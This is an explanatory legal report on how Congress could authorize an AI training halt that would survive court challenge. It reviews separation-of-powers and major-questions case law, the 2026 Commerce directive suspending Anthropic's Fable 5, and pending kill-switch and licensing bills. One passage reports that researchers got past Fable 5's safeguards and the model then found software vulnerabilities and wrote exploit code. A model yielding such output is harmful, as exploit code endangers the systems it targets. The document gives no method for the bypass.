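# How Congress could authorize a halt to AI training that courts would uphold

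## What is a training halt, and why would it need an act of Congress?

A training halt is a binding government order or statute that stops or suspends the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. It can be firm-specific, binding one named developer and its named models, or sector-wide, binding every developer in a defined class. No US statute expressly authorizes any official to order either kind. Congress could create that power, but a developer ordered to halt would very probably sue, so the statute would have to be worded to survive a court challenge.

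Training produces an AI model. A developer starts with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. Software feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired result, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats these steps an enormous number of times. For the largest models, a single run can use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and further rounds of training follow before release.

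A government could stop such a run because it is so large and slow. Only a handful of US companies can pay to train the most capable, or "frontier," models, and they do so in big data centers with known addresses and conspicuous power bills. Engineers also save copies of the weights at intervals, so a company ordered to stop would lose time and pay for idle chips but could later resume close to where it left off. Later rounds of training would be harder to stop, since some need far fewer chips. A government could not stop the spread of a finished model whose weights are already public, because anyone can copy them.

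### What a President can do without a statute

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the people who work for him. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is typical. It orders the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", but it only invites AI developers to take part in a voluntary framework.

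An executive order can bind a private company only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the President, and the next President can revoke it with a signature. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A statute binds companies directly and stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

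The leading case on the difference is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike after months of failed wage talks. President Truman feared that a stoppage would leave the army short of weapons, so hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered giving the President a seizure power in 1947, when it rewrote the law on labor disputes, and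 had decided against it.

Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories. In category one, the President acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. This is his strongest position, because he has his own constitutional powers plus everything Congress can delegate to him, and Jackson wrote that the burden of persuasion "would rest heavily upon any who might attack it". In category two, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. In category three, the President acts against the will of Congress and can rely only on whatever constitutional power Congress cannot take from him. Jackson put the steel seizure in category three, and courts uphold few presidential actions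 in that category.

A President who ordered a training halt on his own authority would start in category two at best. The developers would then argue that the case belongs in category three, citing statutes in which Congress chose narrower tools to deal with dangerous technology. The 1947 vote also illustrates a risk of proposing a bill. If Congress debates a power to halt training and votes it down, a later President who claims that power may be worse off than if nobody had proposed it. How much worse is hard to predict, since courts are often wary of reading much into failed bills.

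A President's order to halt training is therefore most likely to be upheld in category one, but it falls there only if a court agrees that Congress granted the power he is using. Three doctrines govern how a court would read the grant.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read vague statutory words as granting powers of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), after the Environmental Protection Agency used a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court required clear authorization, meaning wording that plainly grants the power the government is using, and did not find it. A sector-wide halt would stop work on which companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, so a court is very unlikely to treat it as a minor question.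 Whether a firm-specific halt raises a major question is arguable, but a careful drafter would not rely on a court deciding that it doesn't, especially after *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Court held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include tariffs.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. Judges now decide the best reading themselves, so an agency that stretches a word like "export" or "training" can no longer count on deference. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, and a court will then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A drafter can therefore define "training" in the text, or name the official who will define it and set limits on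 that choice, and either is better than leaving the word undefined.

The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress may delegate. When Congress gives an official discretion, it must also supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only one year, 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it kept the lenient test, though three dissenting justices wanted a stricter one. The test gets somewhat stricter as the power gets larger. A clause that let an official stop any training run he thought undesirable would risk being struck down, but one that named the danger, the evidence required and the limits of the order would probably pass. This is in some tension with the major questions doctrine, so the drafter has to state a large power plainly and also limit it.

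### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The federal government has used existing law to take frontier models out of service once. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter directing it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, the Miami Herald reported.

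The two sides still disagree about whether the danger was real. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. No statute required anyone to resolve this disagreement before the order took effect.

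Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a device in the Export Administration Regulations by which its Bureau of Industry and Security tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a license for some export. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, the tool was familiar but nobody had seen one this broad. Commerce cited two provisions:

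- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation on exports for military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, Russia and China among them.

The regulation is a poor fit. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of provision odd. It also argues that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, which is a larger problem. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. But this requires a release, and a Fable 5 user receives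 only answers to questions and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has long classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

One answer available to Commerce was distillation, the practice of sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the replies. If foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities that way, access resembles transfer. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a different argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He wrote that individual answers might themselves count as controlled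 "technology" if they contain information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. That would justify controls on certain outputs, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but noted that in January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access from abroad. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if the existing statute already covered remote access. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have weighed these arguments without deferring to Commerce, and based on the published arguments, the challengers had the stronger case.

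The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, would not obviously have helped either. It reaches further than export law in some respects, and the Treasury has used it to cut off certain cloud services to Russia. But it applies to dealings with a foreign element, and Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers.

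On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the finding on military-intelligence use, whether other public models had the same capability, what would cause the department to lift the control, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. That question is central to whether the control falls in category one, because if Congress attached a procedure to the power and the department skipped it, the department acted outside the authority Congress granted.

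Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He testified that no interagency review took place and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he compared "is informed" letters with license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review. That comparison does not address the members' point, which concerned the process for bringing a new technology under control.

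Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal software platform on Fable 5, went to court before Anthropic did. It filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. The company asked the judge to vacate the directive and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and it also invoked the protection for informational materials.

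The control lasted 18 days and ended before any judge ruled on it. On June 26 Commerce allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes the letter. Access returned the next day. By the time of the letter, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique and had promised the government earlier access to future models. With the control gone, Legion dropped its suit, which left the legal question open. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

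The directive concerned who could use two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train their successors, so it was not a training halt. Export law would be an even weaker basis for stopping training, because a US company that trains a model in a Texas data center sends nothing abroad. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both accept that model weights are probably controllable technology, so Commerce might require licenses for foreign engineers who handle them. That could badly slow a training run at a company with many foreign staff, but a team of citizens and permanent residents could continue it. Training would be easier to police than use, though, because the data center is a physical chokepoint. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the directive, objected that export controls need such a chokepoint and that a cloud service has none.

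### What the White House relies on now

The administration has been reviewing frontier models before release since June. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The formal basis is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the directive. Under section 3(b), developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order cites the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" in general terms. It names no statute that would compel developers to take part, and it doesn't need one because participation is voluntary.

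Section 3(c) also states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models, and "development" would ordinarily include training. This means only that section 3 does not itself grant such a power, though the R Street Institute reads it as an outright bar on mandatory licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have by statute, including Commerce's export powers, the scope of which is unclear.

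Those powers appear to back the invitation. When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to the same untested theory that Commerce had used in June, and even by his account the tools limit dissemination, not training. Outsiders also cannot check the terms of the reviews. The White House finalized its framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on September 10. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, discussed which models it covers.

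In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress has not enacted such a process for deployment or for training, though pending bills, including the FRONTIER Act, would create one.

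## What statutory words have courts accepted as clear authorization?

Courts expect a statute to use plainer words when the government claims a bigger power under it, but they have no list of approved phrases. No court has ruled on a statute about training halts, so a drafter has to reason from cases about other large powers. The Supreme Court's decisions in such cases since 2021 show fairly well which wording is risky. The Court has upheld general wording less often, and usually for reasons that would not support a halt.

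### Four refusals, 2021 to 2023

In four cases between August 2021 and June 2023, the Court blocked a large federal program because it found no clear authorization. Each time, the government relied on a short, general phrase.

| Case | Words the government relied on | What it used them for |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases | A ban on evictions across most of the country |
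| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, affecting 84 million workers |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | A nationwide shift of electricity generation away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs | Cancellation of $430 billion in student debt |

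All four phrases could be read the way the government read them. An eviction ban may well slow a virus, and closing coal plants reduces emissions. In the student loan case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why the Court was reluctant to accept such readings, using the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Two days at an amusement park would be fun, but most people would think the babysitter had gone too far unless the parent had clearly agreed to a trip.

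The eviction case shows how surrounding words can narrow a general phrase. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from certain properties for 120 days. When that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a broader one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alabama Ass'n of Realtors v. Department of Health* (2021). The version the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) protected tenants who declared financial need in any county with substantial or high COVID-19 transmission. The public health statute the CDC relied on allowed whatever regulations the responsible official judged necessary. The statute's next sentence listed examples such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination, and ended with "other measures". Six justices thought an eviction ban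 had too little in common with the listed examples for the statute to authorize it.

The workplace vaccine case depended more on the role of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards. According to Faegre Drinker (2022), the Court held that OSHA could not regulate "the hazards of daily life" just because people also face them at work.

A clause telling an official to ensure the safe development of AI, or to take measures necessary to prevent catastrophic harm, would have the same weakness. The government could argue that a halt is one way to ensure safety, but the developer would cite these four cases.

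### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the most useful of these decisions to a drafter, because seven justices wrote opinions and several of them discussed what wording would have been enough. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which gives the President economic powers once he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Its key clause pairs nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of transaction, including "importation", in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs, relying on the words "regulate" and "importation". The tariffs were 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent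 on imports from all trading partners, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point.

On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the two words did not authorize tariffs. Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the textual analysis in Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts that applied the major questions doctrine, so those parts are not binding precedent (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, and Thomas also dissented separately.

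The six justices gave the most weight to the fact that Congress had listed many specific powers and left out tariffs. When Congress lets the President tax imports, it uses words like "duty" or "surcharge". The government could not name one statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Kagan, writing for herself, Sotomayor and Jackson, multiplied the clause's verbs by its transactions and counted 99 actions that it allows. Apart from the disputed one, regulating imports, none of them raises revenue. The government's reading would also have made the clause partly unconstitutional, because the clause covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

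Kavanaugh thought the result made little sense because everyone agreed that IEEPA allowed the President to block all imports from China, yet the majority would not let him impose even a one-dollar tariff on them. The majority answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money.

A training halt is a prohibition, so several of IEEPA's verbs would suit it, but the statute could still fail to authorize a halt because of the transactions those verbs apply to. All of those transactions require a foreign interest in the property, and a US company's training run in a US data center has no obvious foreign interest unless a court counted foreign investment in the company.

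Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on more than IEEPA's text. In their view, Congress delegates tariff power only "in explicit terms, and subject to strict limits". One trade statute caps a surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days, and others require investigations and public hearings first. The government's reading of IEEPA would have let the President avoid all of these limits by declaring an emergency. No previous President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its nearly fifty years.

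#### Emergencies and foreign affairs

The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes because Congress deliberately writes them broadly. Roberts rejected this, as the Court had in the student loan case. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis. Kavanaugh gave the emergency setting more weight. He read IEEPA as deliberately granting flexibility for unforeseeable crises and pointed to its limits, such as a default one-year term for each emergency and reports to Congress. Kagan did not need to settle the point because she did not use the doctrine.

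The justices disagreed more sharply about foreign affairs. Kavanaugh would exempt foreign affairs statutes from the doctrine because Congress has given Presidents wide discretion in that field since the 1790s. Roberts replied that an exemption made little sense for tariffs, since the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own, and he did not decide the question for other foreign affairs powers. Gorsuch suggested that the doctrine may apply with less force where the Constitution gives the President some independent power over the subject. He also warned that Kavanaugh's exemption would be hard to limit, because climate change and COVID-19 had foreign dimensions too, and the Court had applied the doctrine to both.

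A government defending a training halt would probably cite competition with China or the danger of foreign attack. That argument would be weak under Gorsuch's test, because the president has no obvious independent power to stop an American company's research at home. Kavanaugh might be more receptive if the statute concerned foreign threats. But he also stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America, and a domestic training run is more like those goods than like imports.

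More justices support the doctrine than the three who voted for Roberts's reasoning. Kavanaugh, in an opinion that Thomas and Alito joined, called himself "a strong proponent" of it. He disagreed with Roberts about whether IEEPA was clear enough and whether foreign affairs cases are exempt. Six of the nine justices who decided *Learning Resources* would probably demand clear authorization in a dispute about training inside the United States.

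### Wording that held

The strongest precedent for fairly general wording is *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). Section 232(b) of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President "take such action" as "he deems necessary" to "adjust the imports" of an article once an investigation finds that those imports threaten national security. President Ford used this power to charge license fees on imported oil, and the Court unanimously upheld the fees, although the subsection mentions no fees or duties.

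Roberts had to explain in *Learning Resources* why "adjust the imports" had been enough when "regulate" and "importation" were not. He gave two reasons: section 232 contains much stronger words of discretion, and a neighboring subsection refers to a "duty or other import restriction", which makes it natural to read duties into the power. Kavanaugh objected that the 1976 Court had not relied on either reason. He may be right, but six justices have now endorsed Roberts's account, so a drafter should write the statute with that explanation in mind.

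Discretionary language can't have been enough by itself, because the public health statute in the eviction case also let an official judge what was necessary, and the government lost. Section 232 differed because it applied narrowly, to imports of a particular article, and required an investigation first.

*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) is the best precedent for relying on a catch-all clause. On the day it blocked the workplace vaccine rule, the Court allowed a vaccine mandate for health care workers, as SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* records. The Department of Health and Human Services had imposed the mandate on facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money, under a statute that didn't mention vaccines but let the Secretary set requirements he found "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. The 5–4 majority stressed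 that the department regularly imposed safety conditions on these facilities and that states commonly required health care workers to be vaccinated. The first official to order a training halt could not rely on the same reasoning. The department was attaching conditions to federal money, in its own field, after decades of similar rules, while a halt would bind private companies whether or not they took federal money, and there would be no earlier halts to cite.

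In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Court applied IEEPA to the settlement that freed the American hostages in Iran. Presidents Carter and Reagan had canceled court orders that American creditors had obtained against Iranian assets, ordered the transfer of those assets, and suspended the creditors' claims. The Court held that IEEPA, which contains the words "nullify" and "transfer", authorized the first two steps. It found no words that authorized the suspension, but upheld it because Presidents had long settled such claims with foreign governments, Congress had gone along with the practice, and the President had some power of his own over agreements with other countries. Roberts called the decision "exceedingly narrow". A President who halted training would have no comparable practice to cite, so he would need explicit statutory words like those that authorized the first two steps.

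### Six drafting rules

The cases support six rules for the clause that grants the power. The first two matter most.

1. Name the act. The clause should use "stop", "suspend" or "prohibit", and it should apply them to "training". *Learning Resources* shows that "regulate" will not cover a distinct power that Congress usually names. A power to license training would be safer than a power to regulate it, but still not safe. Gorsuch cited *Ex parte Burnett*, an Alabama case from 1857 in which the town of Cahaba had authority to license liquor sellers and set the fee at $1,000. The court held that so high a fee amounted to a ban, and that a power to license did not include a power to prohibit.

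2. Name the object. In *Dames & Moore* the government won on the text where IEEPA identified both the action and the kind of property. In *NFIB v. OSHA* it had only "working conditions", which a court could confine to dangers specific to the workplace. A halt clause should refer to the training of an AI model by a developer, and it should state whether training includes later rounds on a model that already exists. Otherwise a developer will argue that the order reaches only the first big run.

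3. State the scale. In *Biden v. Nebraska* the government had a power to "waive or modify" loan rules and used it to cancel $430 billion of debt. If Congress wants to allow a sector-wide halt, the clause should authorize an order that binds every developer in a defined class. A court might well refuse to stretch a firm-specific power that far. Congress could also record that it knows a halt may cost developers billions of dollars. Such a finding grants no power, but it makes it harder to argue that Congress never meant to decide so large a question.

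4. Say who decides. *Algonquin* supports giving a named official the judgment about what is necessary. The choice of official matters too, because the Court distrusts agencies that leave their field. It objected when the CDC regulated housing and when OSHA regulated public health. If the chosen department has little experience with AI, the statute should add the subject to its duties.

5. Set limits. According to *Learning Resources*, Congress grants tariff power "clearly and with careful constraints". A drafter might expect limits to weaken a halt power, but they make it more secure in court, because they show that Congress thought about how officials would use it. A cap on duration, a required finding and a report to Congress would all serve.

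6. Do not rely on a catch-all. The phrase "other measures" did not save the eviction ban. Words like "and other appropriate action" are still useful for minor steps that go with a halt, such as an order to preserve saved copies of the weights. The halt itself should rest on its own words.

Congress followed most of these rules in 1794. Thomas's dissent describes an act that let President Washington "lay an embargo on all ships and vessels" in American ports, including American-owned ships. He could do so when "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require", but only while Congress was out of session. The act specifies the action, the object, the scale, the person who decides and a limit. Thomas cited it as a delegation of power over foreign commerce, where courts have tolerated very broad standards, so a halt on domestic training would need a more exact trigger than public safety.

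### How the different groups of justices would read the clause

Congress could write, "The Secretary may order a developer, or every developer in a covered class, to stop or suspend the training of a covered AI model." The justices differ over method, but most should find that these words grant the power to halt training.

Gorsuch asks for the most clarity. He wants Congress to address precisely any extraordinary power it gives away, but he denied requiring magic words. He wrote that "tariff" or "tax on imported goods" would have been enough in *Learning Resources*. By the same reasoning, "halt", "suspend" or "cease" should be enough to authorize a halt to AI training.

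Kavanaugh looks at four things when the wording is general: whether the government is finding a new power in an old statute, how officials have read the statute before, whether the subject falls within the agency's expertise, and whether the language is oblique. A new statute written for training halts would do well on all four, but it could do worse as it aged. OSHA lost partly because its provision was forty years older than the pandemic, and a future government would face the same objection if it used a 2027 halt clause against a very different way of building AI. The word "training" in the statute would not help if the new method did not involve training in the ordinary sense.

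Barrett looks for the most natural meaning of words in context. She counts the Constitution as part of that context, so she expects Congress to make the big policy choices itself. Unlike Gorsuch, she accepts "less obvious" clues that Congress has delegated one of those choices. The placement of a halt power in the statute could matter to her. The Court has often repeated that Congress does not "hide elephants" in "mouseholes", and a halt power in its own section, under a heading that names it, is easier to accept as a deliberate choice than the same words in a list of penalties.

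Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson use ordinary interpretation. Kagan said she reads the words in the context of the wider statute and applies some common sense about how Congress usually delegates. Other provisions of the bill can therefore help show that it authorizes a halt. A penalty for training in breach of a halt, or a procedure for lifting one, makes sense only if someone has the power to order a halt. Jackson would also read the House and Senate committee reports, which she regards as among the best evidence of what Congress wanted, and a committee can easily describe the halt power in its report. But Gorsuch distrusts legislative history, and the majority in *Learning Resources* gave it little weight, so everything essential should also be in the bill's text.

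Thomas is the justice least likely to be satisfied by clear wording. He voted to uphold the tariffs partly because he regards importing as a privilege that Congress may let the President control. But for commerce within the country, he wrote, Congress may not delegate the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property, however clearly it does so. He could therefore find that even a plainly worded halt clause delegates too much. The best answer to that objection depends on how much the statute itself decides about when a halt may happen, and *FCC v. Consumers' Research* is more relevant to that question than the major questions cases are.

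### What a failed bill can do

In 1947, Congress rejected an amendment to the Taft-Hartley Act that would have authorized seizures, and that rejection counted against Truman in the steel case. The act instead let the President ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute was unsettled after that, he had to report to Congress, which could decide what to do next.

Truman did not use that procedure in 1952, and the justices who ruled against him used the 1947 vote differently. Black treated it as evidence that Congress had not authorized seizure. Justice Felix Frankfurter went further, reasoning that Congress had considered this very power and withheld it, so a court should treat the refusal much like an express prohibition. Robert Jackson put more weight on what Congress had enacted. He placed the seizure in his weakest category because he found that three statutory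 procedures covered the field and Truman had followed none of them.

The modern Court uses similar evidence. In the workplace vaccine case, it observed that Congress had passed major pandemic laws but "declined to enact any measure similar" to OSHA's rule (quoted in JD Supra). In *West Virginia v. EPA*, it noted that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to adopt a program like the agency's. Other decisions are more cautious. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV* (1990), the Court warned against drawing firm conclusions from a bill's failure. A bill can fail because members dislike the idea, run out of time, or believe existing law already covers the matter.

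How much a failed AI bill would weaken a later President's case for ordering a halt depends on how it failed. The worst case would be a repeat of 1947, in which Congress strikes a halt clause from an AI bill and then enacts the rest, with reporting duties or safety tests instead. A recorded vote against a separate halt bill would be weaker evidence, though a developer would certainly cite it. A bill that never reaches a vote should count for little. Any bill pending in December 2026 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first, and a court would have trouble treating that lapse as a decision by Congress.

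Failed halt bills would weaken the legal position of a President who tried to halt training under an older statute, such as the export control law that Commerce used in June. They would hardly matter if Congress later enacted an express halt power, unless Congress narrowed that bill before passing it. If an early draft allowed sector-wide halts and the final act allowed only firm-specific ones, a court would be very unlikely to read the wider power back in.

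A sponsor who fears losing the halt clause can add a sentence providing that the act does not limit authority under any other law. That would weaken the argument that Congress had ruled out a halt under other laws. It would not create a power to halt training, so a President would still have to find that power in an older statute.

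## Which bills would authorize a halt, and do their words reach training?

Several bills in Congress would let the government stop an AI model, but most concern finished models. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering training, and its orders would bind one developer at a time.

Congress can bring about a halt in four ways, which leave different decisions to the executive branch.

- It can impose the halt itself by making it unlawful to train a defined kind of model. No official then has to claim a power, so the major questions doctrine hardly matters. The difficulty lies in the definition, and only another act of Congress can lift the ban if it proves to be a mistake.
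- It can let an official order a firm-specific halt. The official has to justify stopping that company, and its rivals carry on training.
- It can let an official order a sector-wide halt. This suits a danger that comes from a method every laboratory uses. It also costs the most, so it needs the plainest words.
- It can require a license, as it does for nuclear power plants. The default is then no, and the government can stop a project simply by not approving it. A great deal depends on which step needs the license, because a license to release a model leaves its training alone.

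Six proposals use one of these forms or something close to it.

| Bill | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Form of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-CA), Rep. Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four others | In the House since July 23; Trahan released a revision in November | Orders against one developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) | Discussion draft | Emergency orders, plus limits on the growth of capabilities |
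| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D-CA) | In the Senate since December 3 | License to release a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) | In the House since July 23 | Orders to slow or shut down a system |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) | In the Senate since September 2025 | Testing as a condition of deployment |
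| Ban on artificial superintelligence | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) | Sponsors announced it in September 2026 | Congress imposes the ban itself |

None of these bills has become law. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working that month on another bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

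### Bills about finished models

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order the "slow down or shutdown" of any system capable of causing a catastrophe. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the order as going to a company in an emergency, so the power appears to apply to individual companies.

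The weak point is the object of those verbs, because people shut down things that are running, and a model in training may not count. In later rounds of training, a model often does run. Reinforcement learning, for example, has the model attempt tasks and then adjusts its weights based on how well it did, and a court could fairly call that a system in operation. In the first big run, the model does little except predict the next piece of text. A developer would argue that there is no system yet to shut down, let alone one that can cause a catastrophe. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, seems to have had running systems in mind too. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

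The MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing bill. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and promised oversight of the most dangerous AI "development". But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the approval it requires comes before release. They think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Unless another clause extends the license to training, a developer could train a model and use it internally indefinitely without approval. The license would still discourage some training, since few companies will spend billions of dollars on a model they may never sell. To stop training directly, the bill would have to require a license before a training run starts.

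The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same gap. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part, handing over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not "deploy" its system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. Deployment means giving people outside the company access, so the prohibition does not cover training, which happens inside the company, although the department would learn a good deal about it.

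It is harder to tell whether the SAFE AI Act would reach training. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models." If the bill itself used those words, a court would have to decide whether stopping a model includes stopping its creation. The discussion draft followed about two weeks later, and Hashim and colleagues found that it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That power matters more for training, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

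A limit on the rate at which capabilities grow would constrain training even if the clause never mentioned it, because capabilities grow mainly through training. It is doubtful that the limit could support a halt. An official might set the permitted growth at zero, but a developer would reply that a power to limit a rate is not a power to stop, and could cite *Ex parte Burnett*, the liquor license case. The sponsors could avoid this argument by adding that a limit may include a complete suspension of training.

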